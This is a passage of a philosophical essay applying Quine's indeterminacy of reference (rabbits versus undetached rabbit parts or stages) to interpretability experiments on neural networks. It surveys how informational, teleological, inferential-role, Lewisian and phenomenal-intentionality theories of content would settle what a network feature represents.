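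Xie and Alanwar changed the model's inputs and training and measured the effect on its predictions. They did not swap an internal variable that carried the ball's identity. Their comparison concerns whether a ball is present and where, so the results would be the same if someone exchanged the hidden ball for an identical one. Research on persistence often leaves this difference untested. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) points out that distinguishing possible from impossible events does not directly measure persistence, and instead tests whether a model retains the direction of an object that is out of view. That test still does not show whether the model treats a later object as the same one.

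Some tests do depend on identity, such as those that require a model to follow one of several similar objects. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) describes a system that handles such questions by using a separate program to track objects while they are hidden. Its success would show that the whole system can follow an object, but not that the video-language model has an internal state that does so.

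None of these experiments tests whether a network represents rabbit stages. The studies of grouping and counting mostly use still pictures, in which the answers are the same whether the network represents rabbits or rabbit stages. To test for stages, an experimenter would have to find a value that stays with one animal across frames, then swap it with a similar animal's value, as in the carrot test.

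The same method could help with another candidate, the sum of all the parts a rabbit has at a given moment. This sum fills the same space as the rabbit, so questions about grouping, counting and colour have the same answers for both. But if the rabbit loses a tuft of fur, the rabbit survives and the sum does not. Berto discusses a familiar objection to similar arguments about tables and the molecules that make them up. The objection is that someone must already believe the table and the molecules are two things to accept that one would survive and the other would not. The experimenter can avoid that dispute, because she only has to find out whether the network carries the same value forward after the fur is gone. If it does, the value follows something that can lose a part, as a rabbit can. A critic could still argue that the value links successive stages or sums that belong to the same rabbit.

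## Whether a systematic reinterpretation fits every intervention result

The predictions for undetached rabbit parts in the counting and grouping tests assumed that a state which seems to represent sameness really does, and that a count is a count of items one by one. Quine would not have granted this, because he held that a translator can keep translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" by "compensatorily juggling" the translation of "same" and related words. A critic of the experiments can likewise keep interpreting a network's state as representing undetached rabbit parts by reinterpreting its other states.

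### Two rabbits, state by state

Suppose the image model is looking at two rabbits on a lawn, each of which fills three patches. Patches 1, 2 and 3 show the ear, back and foot of a rabbit that is white except for that foot, which is brown. Patches 4, 5 and 6 show the ear, back and foot of a brown rabbit. The model computes the following states:

- rᵢ is 1 if feature 412 is on at patch i, as it is at all six patches.
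- kᵢ is a tag, which is 1 for the first three patches and 2 for the other three.
- sᵢⱼ is 1 if patches i and j have the same tag, and 0 if they do not.
- n is the number of different tags among the patches where rᵢ = 1.
- wᵢ is 1 if most of the patches with patch i's tag are white, and 0 if they are not.

The model uses s, n and w to answer questions about sameness, number and colour. In the table, "the thing at patch 3" is a whole rabbit on the first reading and a foot on the second.

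| State | Rabbit reading | Parts reading |
|---|---|---|
| r₃ = 1 | The thing at patch 3 is a rabbit. | The thing at patch 3 is an undetached rabbit part. |
| s₁₃ = 1 | The things at patches 1 and 3 are the same. | The things at patches 1 and 3 are parts of the same rabbit. |
| s₃₆ = 0 | The things at patches 3 and 6 are not the same. | The things at patches 3 and 6 are not parts of the same rabbit. |
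| n = 2 | There are two rabbits. | There are two undetached rabbit parts, if all the parts of one rabbit count as one. |
| w₃ = 1 | The thing at patch 3 is mostly white. | The thing at patch 3 and the other parts of the same rabbit are, taken together, mostly white. |

Everything in both columns is true of the scene. The experimenter runs the grouping test by changing k₃ from 1 to 2. This lowers s₁₃ to 0 and raises s₃₆ to 1. It also lowers w₃ to 0, because all the patches with tag 2 are brown. On the rabbit reading, the model now represents the rabbit at patch 3 as the brown one. On the parts reading, it represents the foot at patch 3 as belonging to the brown rabbit.

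If she instead changes the second rabbit's three tags to 1, n falls to 1. The model then represents either one rabbit or parts that all belong to one rabbit. If she gives patch 3 a new tag, n rises to 3, and again both readings fit the answer. The earlier prediction that a network representing parts would answer "many" came from combining the parts reading of feature 412 with the ordinary reading of the count.

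The two counts always match, as long as no part belongs to two rabbits. In that case, "is part of the same rabbit as" is an equivalence relation, which means that every rabbit part has this relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it links a to b and b to c, it links a to c. It therefore sorts the parts into separate groups, one for each rabbit, so the number of groups is the number of rabbits.

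Rabbit stages work in a similar way. Williams, who gives detailed rules for interpreting a fragment of English in terms of rabbits, stages or parts, considers the rabbits in a hutch on Tuesday. If stages last only an instant, one rabbit has infinitely many, but a critic who counts stages of the same rabbit as one still gets 1. This way of counting gives strange results if a rabbit splits in two like an amoeba. A stage from before the split counts as the same as the later stages of both new rabbits, but the later stages of one don't count as the same as those of the other. If "exactly one" means "one, and every other is the same as it", then the hutch held exactly one rabbit and also at least two. Real rabbits don't split, so an experimenter can't test this case.

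Descriptions of longer periods also seemed hard to apply to stages, because no one-second stage sleeps all afternoon. Williams lets such a description be true of a stage relative to a period. For example, "slept all afternoon" is true of a rabbit stage relative to a particular afternoon if the rabbit it belongs to slept through that afternoon.

The last row of the table follows a rule that Williams proposes in answer to Evans. "White" applies to a part if that part and its companions together have a white outer surface, and the context determines the companions. The brown foot of a white rabbit counts as "white" when the topic is rabbits, because its companions are then the other parts of the rabbit, but as "brown" when the topic is feet, because they are then the other parts of the foot. The critic therefore doesn't need one fixed meaning for "white" that works for rabbits, feet and houses.

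### The argument in general form

A network consists of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the input and other variables. An intervention d replaces some of these functions with chosen values. Let N(x; d) be the network's complete output on input x under d. A complete output includes the question, as in "How many? Two."

An interpretation assigns contents to the values of the variables. For an interpretation I, let C(I, o, x) be 1 if the output o, interpreted by I, is correct about the scene in x, and 0 if it is not. Let I be the rabbit reading and J the parts reading. The critic's argument has three premises:

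1. The functions and the chosen values determine N(x; d) for every input and every intervention, whatever contents anyone assigns.
2. The two readings agree on when each complete output is correct, so that C(I, o, x) = C(J, o, x) for every output o and every scene x.
3. An intervention can count against an interpretation only through the output it produces and whether that output is correct.

From the first two premises it follows that

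C(I, N(x; d), x) = C(J, N(x; d), x) for every x and d.

With the third, it follows that no intervention could count against one reading without counting equally against the other.

Premise 1 is true of any network, since its functions operate on numbers and don't contain the contents. The table supports premise 2 for the small model. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which looks too strong because experimenters also consider what a network's intermediate states represent and whether its answers follow from them.

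But the critic can meet this demand in the example. In each row of the table, the two contents are true in exactly the same scenes. If an experimenter sets s₁₃ to 0 and works out which answers would be correct if its new content were true, she gets the same answers on both readings. Some interventions leave the model with states that cannot all be true together, but they do so on both readings. So premise 3 can be weakened to allow evidence from every state in the model, and the argument still works.

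Here there is only one algorithm, and the experimenter knows every step of it. It compares tags, counts the distinct ones and finds the most common colour. She could correctly predict the result of every intervention and still not know whether the algorithm keeps track of rabbits or of rabbit parts. The small XOR networks posed a different problem, because many circuits and algorithms fitted the same network.

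### Whether the adjustments can be completed

The second premise is harder to defend for a system that does more than the small model. Quine never produced two complete translations that differed in this way. He had no doubt that rival translations were possible, but he thought producing one would take a whole second translation project. Williams doubts that anyone can give a general proof that the readings agree on every sentence, so he tests the difficult cases instead.

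Fodor's conjunction is the hardest case for a systematic reinterpretation. Suppose a network has a state b that seems to represent whether a single item is both a rabbit and an ear, and b stays at 0 when a rabbit's ear is in view. On the parts reading, b is then wrong. Williams suggests that "rabbit" might depend on context, as "white" does, and apply to nothing when the topic is ears. But the context could change halfway through the sentence "something is both a rabbit and an ear", which would make it true. Someone who accepted this would have to take "this is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit" as a plain statement of fact, where most people would hear a pun.

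With a network, the critic can also reinterpret "both" and say that b represents whether all the parts of some rabbit are also all the parts of some ear, which is never the case. This restores the agreement, but a state that behaves like "and" then no longer means "and". Williams keeps the meanings of "and" and "not" fixed, which is a fairer test of whether the parts reading works.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has claimed a full equivalence for richer versions of these rules. Williams replies that predicates in such versions may apply to sets of parts rather than to the parts themselves. Each rabbit has exactly one set of all its parts, so a critic who switches to these sets no longer has to adjust sameness and number. But he has also given up the claim that feature 412 represents undetached rabbit parts.

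### Rabbits and carrots

Premise 2 is in fact easiest to satisfy with readings that nobody would take seriously. Pair every rabbit with a different carrot, and let φ swap the members of each pair and leave everything else alone. Then reread each state about a rabbit as a state about its carrot, and each property F as a new property F*, where

F*(φ(a)) is true if and only if F(a) is true.

"That rabbit is white" becomes "that carrot's partner is white", which is true in the same scenes. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, calls φ a *proxy function* and explains that making the swap in every possible situation leaves every sentence true in the same situations as before. Sameness and number need no adjustment, because each rabbit has one carrot. Nimtz notes that the procedure fails for undetached parts, because one rabbit has many of them. This is why the critic had to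 adjust the sameness and counting states by hand.

If the three premises showed that nothing determines whether feature 412 represents rabbits or their parts, they would also show that nothing determines whether it represents rabbits or carrots. That is a good reason to reject premise 3, even in its weaker form.

An obvious repair is to require contents to covary with causes, so that a state can represent things of some kind only if such things normally help to turn it on and adding or removing them affects it. An experimenter can easily test whether carrots meet this requirement. Feature 412 stays on when she locks a rabbit's carrot in a cellar, and it goes off when she puts the carrot in front of the camera and takes the rabbit away.

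She can't exclude undetached rabbit parts this way, because they help turn the feature on and she can't remove them all without removing the rabbit. Williams makes the same point about language. Rabbits, their stages and their parts are all in the place where we would look for the cause of the word.

Nimtz works out how much such requirements exclude, using only facts about behaviour that Quine would accept. Speakers react to particular regions of a scene, so on a correct reading the thing represented must be in the region they react to. This excludes candidates that are never in the scene, such as the whole universe minus the rabbit, and those that are nearby but in the wrong place, such as the rabbit's shadow. It leaves candidates such as the animal's surface, which coincides with part of the animal. Nimtz concludes that, at worst, these facts leave undecided whether a word like "tiger"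 refers to tigers, their surfaces or their textures.

Whether the requirement rules out surfaces as referents depends on how finely we divide causes. If a tiger and its surface count as one cause, the requirement can't separate them. Nimtz says that a finer division would settle the reference. For a camera, though, a finer division might wrongly select the surface instead of the tiger, since the nearest cause of the image is the lit fur facing the lens.

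Nimtz also argues that a word should apply to things of one kind, because speakers who use it in the same way in similar situations have given no sign of switching between kinds. This would rule out reading feature 412 as representing an ear in one picture and a paw in the next. "Undetached rabbit part" is a mixed category, but it covers all the parts in every picture, so it involves no switching.

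The philosopher Hilary Putnam resisted causal requirements of this kind by arguing that the word "cause" can itself be reinterpreted. David Lewis gave the standard reply that the requirement concerns causation itself, not the sentences people use to state it. This reply is easy to accept for a network, because the experimenter actually moves a carrot and reads a number.

### The cost of the more complicated reading

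Even if the parts reading fits the intervention results, it seems worse because it is more complicated. It replaces "is the same as" with "is part of the same rabbit as", and it also complicates "two" and "white". This argument from simplicity is better than one based on the length of a feature label, because it compares whole interpretations.

In Williams's rules, the stage and parts readings are more complex because they need extra basic relations. The stage reading needs one that links stages of the same thing across time. The parts reading needs that one and another that links parts of the same thing across space. But Williams points out that anyone who believes in lasting objects needs some account of what makes stages belong to the same object, even if it is only that they just do. The rabbit reading leaves this account implicit in the word "rabbit", while the parts reading states it,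 so the difference in complexity is smaller than it looks in the table.

One might also object that the parts reading relies on rabbits, since s₁₃ now represents whether two parts belong to the same rabbit. The critic could answer that his linking relation is basic, and that "part of the same rabbit" is only how he explains it to people who already talk about rabbits. Or he could accept the objection, in which case the network as a whole would represent facts about rabbits, but feature 412 would still represent their parts.

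It is harder to say why simplicity should matter at all. Quine let it guide the translator, who could even accept a few bad fits in return for a neater dictionary, but he did not think this made the neater dictionary true. As with feature labels, better predictions can't be the reason, because the two readings make the same ones. Simplicity could still decide between them if part of what makes an interpretation correct is being the simplest one that fits. Evans seems to have thought so about languages, but this is a claim about the nature of content, and no experiment on the network could establish it.

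### Contents that match the network's own parts

Perhaps an interpretation should also match the network's structure. "Undetached rabbit part" combines "undetached", "rabbit" and "part". If a state can have a compound content only when the network builds it from states for the components, feature 412 can't represent undetached rabbit parts unless it depends on a feature for parts. In the experiment imagined earlier, switching off such a feature affected feature 7,093 but not feature 412, so only feature 7,093 could have the compound content.

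Under this requirement, the critic's argument would fail even if his table is correct, because two readings could agree about every scene and still differ in how well they match the network's structure. The requirement would also make interventions directly relevant to the choice between rabbits and their parts, which nothing else in this section has done.

However, the structure of a vehicle need not match the structure of its content. For example, according to Jacob, Fodor held that the concepts WATER and H₂O are two mental symbols with the same content. A thinker needs the symbols H and 2 to have the concept H₂O, but not to have WATER. If Fodor was right, a simple vehicle can have the same content as a compound one, so the simplicity of feature 412 doesn't rule out any interpretation of it.

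Jacob thinks this view makes content too coarse to explain what people do. Oedipus drinks from a mug because he believes it contains water, and he may have no belief about H₂O. If the belief that the mug contains water has the same content as the belief that it contains H₂O, the two differ only in their symbols, and content no longer explains why he drinks. Someone persuaded by this has a reason to think that contents themselves have structure, which makes the requirement more plausible.

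It would still need a rule for deciding which of a state's inputs count as ingredients of its content. A unit that detects rabbits from ears and outlines depends on an ear detector, but few people would conclude that it represents "thing with ears and a rabbit-shaped outline", since the ear is evidence of a rabbit. If every input counted as an ingredient, hardly any state in a deep network would be simple, and the rabbit reading would fail along with the parts reading.

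The small model's structure does not clearly favour the rabbit reading either. To compute s₁₃, the model takes separate activations for an ear and a foot and checks whether they have the same tag. This fits the rabbit reading if the tag works as a name for the rabbit seen at each patch, but it fits the parts reading about as well if the activations represent two different parts and the tag represents the animal they both belong to.

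## What theories of content say about the choice that remains

Experiments on a network cannot establish that a simpler interpretation is more likely to be correct, or that a content has to match the structure of its vehicle. Both questions depend on what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another, which theories of content are meant to explain. Williams and colleagues recommend these theories to interpretability researchers, and ask whether content depends on a vehicle's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. Which experiments are relevant depends on the answer.

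In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models meet the conditions set by several of these theories. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but leave open exactly what the models represent. The important question about feature 412 of the imagined image model is also exactly what it represents.

### What turns a state on

On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Fred Dretske defined this strictly. A state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of its being so is 1. Let s be the fact that feature 412 is on, k the background conditions, R the presence of a rabbit and P the presence of an undetached rabbit part. R and P hold in exactly the same possible scenes, so

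Pr(R | s, k) = Pr(P | s, k).

Given the state, R and P are always equally probable. Requiring a probability of 1 therefore doesn't separate them, and neither does requiring only that the state make a rabbit's presence more likely. Dretske held that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period. This allows a trained state to be wrong later, but R and P were equally probable during learning too.

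The basic idea of Fodor's version, as Jacob explains it, is that a mental symbol means *horse* if it is a causal law that horses make the symbol occur. But other things can cause the symbol too. If a cow on a dark night does, it is unclear why the symbol doesn't mean "horse or cow on a dark night". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor's solution was *asymmetric dependence*: cows cause the symbol only because horses do, while horses would cause it even if cows did not.

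An experimenter could run a rough version of this test. Suppose hares sometimes turn on feature 412. She retrains the model until rabbits no longer turn the feature on, and finds that hares no longer do either. She then retrains the original model until hares no longer turn the feature on, and finds that rabbits still do. The response to hares depends on the response to rabbits and not the other way round, so Fodor could count the responses to hares as mistakes. But no retraining could make the feature respond to the presence of rabbits but not to the presence of undetached rabbit parts, or the reverse, so the dependence is symmetric and favours neither content.

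The philosopher David Pitt traces the disjunction problem to "causal spread" and Quine's problem to "causal superimposition". New inputs can help with spread, because a hare can appear without a rabbit, but not with superimposition, where the candidate causes are always in the same place at the same time.

Informational theorists would count a successful probe as evidence, along with experiments that add things to a scene or remove them. Fodor also required a representation to help cause behaviour, which patching can test. These results would need a further principle to support the claim that feature 412 represents something about rabbits and not their parts, or the reverse. Fodor's principle was a test of which conjunctions a thinker accepts, and it concerns what the thinker does with a state as well as what turns the state on.

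### What a state was kept for

Teleological theories, such as those of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, explain a state's content by its function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, since hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped it. Similarly, a state might have the function of indicating rabbits because indicating them helped earlier animals survive. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough for these theories to apply to language models.

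The problem that White found in evolution is easy to see in training. As with the two probes, the labels for rabbits and for undetached rabbit parts are the same, so training changes the network in the same way whether we describe it as rewarding the network for detecting rabbits or for detecting their parts.

Training on other tasks can provide more evidence. Suppose the researchers also trained the network to count animals, so that the correct answer for a picture of one rabbit was 1. A network that answered with the number of visible parts would have had a higher loss. If feature 412 persisted through training because it helped the network give the right answers, a teleological theorist has some reason to think that its function concerns whole animals. To test whether it persisted for that reason, an experimenter could take copies of the network saved at different points in training, switch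 the feature off in each, and see which errors became more common. But a critic could reply that training preserved a feature for rabbit parts together with a way of counting all the parts of one rabbit as one, since that combination would have had the same loss.

On these theories, interventions also cannot establish content on their own. In *Real Intentionality v.2*, Strawson imagines a robot that collects purple pyramids and a physically identical robot that came into existence by a cosmic accident. Teleological theorists have to say that an evolved creature's states can be about things while those of an accidental duplicate never can, which Strawson finds very hard to believe. Similarly, if two networks had the same parameters, but one was trained and the other was generated at random, they would respond identically to every intervention. A teleological theorist would have to know how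 each network came about before deciding whether its features represented anything.

### What a state does with other states

On inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, a state's content depends on how it interacts with other states, and especially on what the thinker infers from it. The tests of counting and sameness matter most for these theories. If a network treats an ear and a foot as belonging to one item, an inferential-role theorist counts this as part of what gives the state its content, whereas an informational theorist can take it as evidence of a content that something else determines.

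Chalmers describes an experiment that illustrates this kind of evidence. Researchers changed a layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome. The change affected some, but not all, of the inferences that a person with the new belief would make. A researcher could list similar inferences to test for feature 412, including whether the model predicts that one rabbit will have two ears and whether it denies that an ear is a rabbit.

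The critic who reinterprets the whole network will say that its state for "same" represents being part of the same rabbit. An inferential-role theorist can answer by specifying the role that a state must have to represent sameness. If *a* and *b* are the same thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*:

(a = b ∧ Fa) → Fb, for every property F.

"Is part of the same rabbit as" doesn't obey this rule, because a brown foot and a white ear can be parts of the same rabbit. Suppose an experimenter makes the model treat the items at two patches as the same, and everything the model represents about one item, including its colour, its name and what it ate, then carries over to the other. The state the experimenter induced has the role of sameness, so on this theory it represents sameness rather than the relation of being part of the same rabbit.

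The critic may reply that his reading also obeys the rule if he reinterprets every property as he did "white", so that it applies to all the parts of a rabbit or to none. The dispute is then about whether a state that plays this role must represent sameness itself. The rule is too permissive for very simple networks. If a network represented only colours, "is the same colour as" would carry over every property it represented, so the rule would count it as sameness. The rule is more convincing when a network represents many properties of each item. But if the network also represents the foot as brown and the ear as white, the theorist needs a reason to treat these as facts about places on one rabbit rather than about two different items.

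Chalmers notes that theories based on use often leave many contents indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information. For feature 412, the combination works better than either alone. Information excludes carrots, because carrots don't turn the feature on, and inferential role gives at least some reason to exclude rabbit parts. Inferential role could also exclude rabbit stages if the network carried an animal's identity from one video frame to the next.

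Williams and colleagues mention another family of theories, which require relations among internal states to mirror relations among the things those states represent. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies that found this kind of match for colours and directions in language models. With two rabbits on a lawn, the image model's two tags mirror two groups of rabbit parts as well as they mirror the two rabbits, so this kind of match would not favour the rabbit reading.

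### Which interpretation is best

David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a person, Karl, could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. In Lewis's view, Karl has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation assigns to him, and which interpretation is best is an objective matter.

Pautz sets out two of the principles that make an interpretation better. The first is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour largely rational. Suppose Karl reaches for something round. He might want a round thing and believe that one is in front of him, or he might want a saucer of mud and believe that one is in front of him. Both interpretations make his reaching rational, so Lewis added the *humanity principle*, which favours desires that are reasonable to have and beliefs that are reasonable given a person's experience. The first interpretation is better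 on this principle, because Karl experiences something round and a basic desire for a saucer of mud would be unreasonable.

The humanity principle also counts against reinterpreting thoughts about rabbits as thoughts about carrots, because seeing a rabbit is no reason to believe anything about a carrot in a cellar. Pautz suggests a similar reply to a proposal by Williams, in which all thought turns out to be about numbers. But seeing a rabbit is an excellent reason to believe an undetached rabbit part is present, so Lewis needs something more to separate thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about undetached rabbit parts.

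Lewis's answer was to prefer contents that are more natural, which roughly means that they group things by real similarities. According to Pautz, Lewis took this preference to follow from the humanity principle. The standard example is an invented operation called "quus", which gives the same results as "plus" except with numbers too large for anyone to add. Nobody's behaviour shows that they mean "plus" and not "quus", but Lewis's theory favours "plus" because it is more natural. The same reasoning favours "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part", because rabbits share a body plan and an ancestry, while their undetached parts include ears, hearts, front halves and everything in a rabbit except its left foot. Naturalness doesn't help to choose between "triangular" and "trilateral", which seem equally natural.

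Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, says that, roughly, the correct interpretation of a person's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making the theory true. If the rabbit reading and a fully adjusted parts reading make the same claims true, we can't choose between them by truth alone and have to rely on Lewis's preference for natural contents.

Interventions on a network can show how well an interpretation fits, but they can't measure how natural its content is, and naturalness should not make up for a bad fit. For the classifier trained on wolves and huskies, "wolf" is a more natural content than "snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture", but it is a worse interpretation because it doesn't fit the classifier's response to a wolf on grass. An experimenter can use the counting and grouping tests in the same way to check whether "rabbit" fits as well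 as its rivals. If it does, a follower of Lewis can choose it without waiting for an experiment that separates rabbits from their parts.

It is less clear that the preference should apply to a network. Lewis's principles come from everyday psychology, and Chalmers warns that principles which hold for people may not hold for AI systems. An image model might sort animals by a texture pattern that no person has noticed. A follower of Lewis can reply that naturalness concerns real similarities, not human habits, so such a texture could still be the preferred content under his theory. But if the preference follows from what it is reasonable to believe, it applies most clearly to things that have beliefs, and it is doubtful that an image model has any.

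Williams has also defended a theory based on interpretation, which Chalmers describes as teleological for perception and interpretationist for thought. In *Reply to critics*, Williams considers twisted interpretations of the concepts of an imagined person, Sally. A theory of the form Chalmers describes would not settle the rabbit case at the level of perception, because selection can't separate rabbits from their parts. The choice would depend on how Sally reasons and acts, as it does for Lewis.

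Pautz raises a different difficulty. The humanity principle compares Karl's beliefs with his experience, but an experience of something round already has a content, which the theory must also explain. Lewis suggested that a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of something round. Pautz thinks sensory experience has to play a more basic role, and *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* develops an account that combines consciousness with Lewis's approach.

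### The argument from determinate thought

Supporters of phenomenal intentionality give consciousness a larger role still. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that what a mental state feels like is independent of what it is about. With George Graham, they later used Quine's problem as an argument, which Pautz reconstructs in steps. Simplified, it runs:

1. People's thoughts are determinately about rabbits and not about undetached rabbit parts.
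2. The physical facts don't make them so.
3. If the physical facts don't, only the experience of thinking could.
4. Therefore, the experience of thinking does.

Philosophers call this experience *cognitive phenomenology*, and it is supposed to go beyond sights, sounds, mental images and emotions. Strawson argues for it by comparing hearing a sentence you understand with hearing a string of nonsense words. You hear sounds in both cases, but with the sentence you also have an experience of understanding. Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, goes further and identifies the contents of thoughts with kinds of this experience.

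Strawson uses the idea to solve what he calls the stopping problem. Lucy thinks about a moose called Mandy, whom she has seen. The causes of her thought include Mandy, the light Mandy reflected and the activity in Lucy's optic nerve, but the thought is about Mandy alone. Strawson argues that this is because Lucy's experience includes taking the thought to be about a particular moose. He argues that if the pyramid-collecting robot's states are about pyramids, they are equally about the signals entering its control system, because nothing in the robot takes them to be about one rather than the other.

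Mandy and the light are at different points in a chain of causes, so an experimenter could change the light without changing the moose. Rabbits and their parts are not at different points in the chain. Lucy's experience would solve Quine's problem as well only if it included taking her thought to be about a moose and not about undetached moose parts, which is a much finer distinction.

The argument therefore depends on a disputed claim about what thinking is like. Graham, Horgan and Tienson hold that thinking "Lo, a rabbit" feels different from thinking "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts". Horgan and Tienson support the general idea with the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about relatives who visit or about going to see them. They say the experience of hearing it changes with the meaning even if the sound does not. But the difference could come from mental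 images, such as a guest on the sofa or a long drive. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that these philosophers have not shown that experience and content vary together in the way their view requires, and doubt that experience determines any content beyond perception.

Even if the two rabbit thoughts feel different, that might show only that they have different vehicles (the internal states that carry content). A probe can distinguish a language model's activations for "rabbit" from its activations for "undetached rabbit part", but this doesn't show what either set of activations refers to. Supporters of the argument need the stronger claim that each feeling necessarily has its content, so that anyone who has the feeling of the "rabbit" thought must be thinking about rabbits.

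Pautz tests this claim by imagining a man called Elmer, whose feelings for "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are swapped while his behaviour, his brain's other functions and all his sensory experiences stay the same. Elmer looks at a whole rabbit, says "There's a rabbit", and insists that he means the animal and not a part of it. If the feeling determines the content, he is now thinking about a rabbit part, which Pautz finds absurd. A supporter could say that the swap is impossible because such feelings are necessarily tied to how a person perceives and acts, but Pautz replies that this adds another unexplained connection to the theory.

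He also argues that step 3 ignores alternatives. Sensory experience, such as seeing and attending to a whole rabbit, might be enough when combined with the functional role of a person's other states. Or having a certain content might be a basic fact that no feeling explains.

### Why the argument leads to dualism

Pautz's best-known worry about the argument is that it conflicts with physicalism, the view that the physical facts determine all the others. Suppose that the experience of thinking determines what a thought is about. If the physical facts determined that experience, they would also determine what the thought was about. But according to step 2, they don't determine what it is about. So the physical facts can't determine the experience either, and physicalism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that phenomenal intentionality is compatible with physicalism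 on its own, but combined with step 2 it leads to dualism, the view that the mind involves something beyond the physical. Graham, Horgan and Tienson acknowledged that their position might be "tantamount to dualism".

A supporter could try to avoid this by identifying the experience of thinking about rabbits with some functional property of the brain. Pautz answers that the functional facts would then be enough to make the thought be about rabbits, so step 2 would be false. It would also be unclear how the theory improves on ordinary physicalist theories, which could appeal to the same functional facts without mentioning experience.

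If the experience is not a physical or functional property, something must still connect it to the brain, because thoughts about rabbits don't arise at random. Pautz argues that the connections would have to be basic laws that nothing else explains. One law would link a brain state to the experience of thinking about rabbits, another would link a different state to the experience of thinking about rabbit parts, and so on. He takes this as a strong reason to look for a theory with fewer basic laws, though not as a refutation of the view. The objection will carry less weight with people who already accept dualism because of pain or colour, though they may not have expected to need extra laws for the experience of thinking about rabbits.

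Pitt proposes to leave the mind–body problem open and study experience from the first-person point of view. Someone who does this can't use step 2 as it stands, because that step implies that the physical facts leave something out. They could say instead that nobody has yet explained how physical facts make a thought be about rabbits. That is easier to accept, but it gives less support to the claim that experience must determine what the thought is about.

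### The same experiments on a brain

The interventions in earlier sections can't separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. If this failure showed that an unconscious network has no determinate content, it would show the same about Elmer. Suppose a scientist could record and change the activity of every neuron in Elmer's brain. She would still have no picture of a rabbit without rabbit parts to use as a donor. A critic could also reinterpret Elmer's brain states as thoroughly as he reinterpreted the network's, because the argument for doing so depends only on a system's having variables that affect one another.

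To reach a conclusion that applies to the network but not to Elmer, we would need to know that consciousness determines content, that nothing else can, and that the network isn't conscious. Those premises would be enough without any interventions, and the interventions don't support them. Goldstein and Levinstein set theories of this kind aside partly because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the experiences these theories require. Chalmers thinks that inferring a system's conscious states from its computational states may require scientific theories of how computational states give rise to conscious ones.

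Strawson would say that introspection provides evidence that the experiments leave out. He claims to know that his conscious thoughts are about particular things as certainly as he knows that he exists. If he is right, each of us has evidence about our own thoughts that no scientist could get by changing our neurons, and we have no such evidence about a network.

It is debatable how much this evidence shows. Graham and Horgan say it is just obvious that content is generally determinate, but Pautz asks how introspection could make anyone certain about such a theoretical matter. He imagines people who are exactly like us except that they lack the special experience of thinking. They would also say that their thoughts were determinately about rabbits, and on Graham and Horgan's view they would be wrong. So if the view is right, people can be badly mistaken about this. A supporter can reply that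 the imagined people have only the inclination to report the experience, while we also have the experience itself as evidence. But this reply works only if the experience reveals the fine difference between rabbits and their parts, which the critics doubt.

A language model's own reports would not help us choose between these contents. It might well write "I mean rabbits, not undetached rabbit parts" because people write such things, and it would do so whether or not its states for "rabbit" represented rabbits.

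People who find phenomenal intentionality plausible also dispute the premises about consciousness. They disagree, for example, about whether unconscious processing that never becomes a thought or an experience, such as the early stages of vision, can have content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horgan and Tienson think that at least some of it does, while others, such as John Searle, deny this. Strawson himself allows that books, road signs and computers can be about things in a derived way. A book that isn't conscious can still be about rabbits because of the people who write and read it. A language model trained on human writing might get determinate contents from people in a similar way, and so might an image model whose training labels people wrote. If so, the source of those contents would be outside the network, and experiments inside it wouldn't find it.

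Chalmers suggests that interpretability researchers could use a notion of content that does not require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees. Strawson objects that without consciousness there is no principled way to limit what counts as representing something, so a puddle would represent everything that affected it. For a trained network, an informational or inferential-role theorist can at least point to the particular roles a state plays in producing the output. But these roles are a better reason to deny that puddles represent things than to conclude that a state represents rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts.

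Another possibility is that content is mildly indeterminate in both brains and networks. It is only mildly so because the evidence still excludes carrots, snow and most other candidates. The remaining contents all fit equally well with everything the person or network does, once the interpreter has made matching changes elsewhere in the interpretation. Similarly, if a few loose hairs are about to fall from a rabbit, it may be indeterminate whether they are still part of it, but people can still think about the rabbit and count it correctly.

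This answer can also explain why our thoughts seem so determinate. When Elmer says "My thought is about rabbits", his word "rabbits" and his thought take the same interpretation. What he says is true if we interpret both as being about rabbits, and also if we interpret both as being about undetached rabbit parts, so he can never catch himself thinking about the wrong one. But he has to give up the idea of a further fact about which of the two he means. Lewis would say that there is such a fact, because rabbits are the more natural candidate, and his reason would apply to the network too if the humanity principle did.
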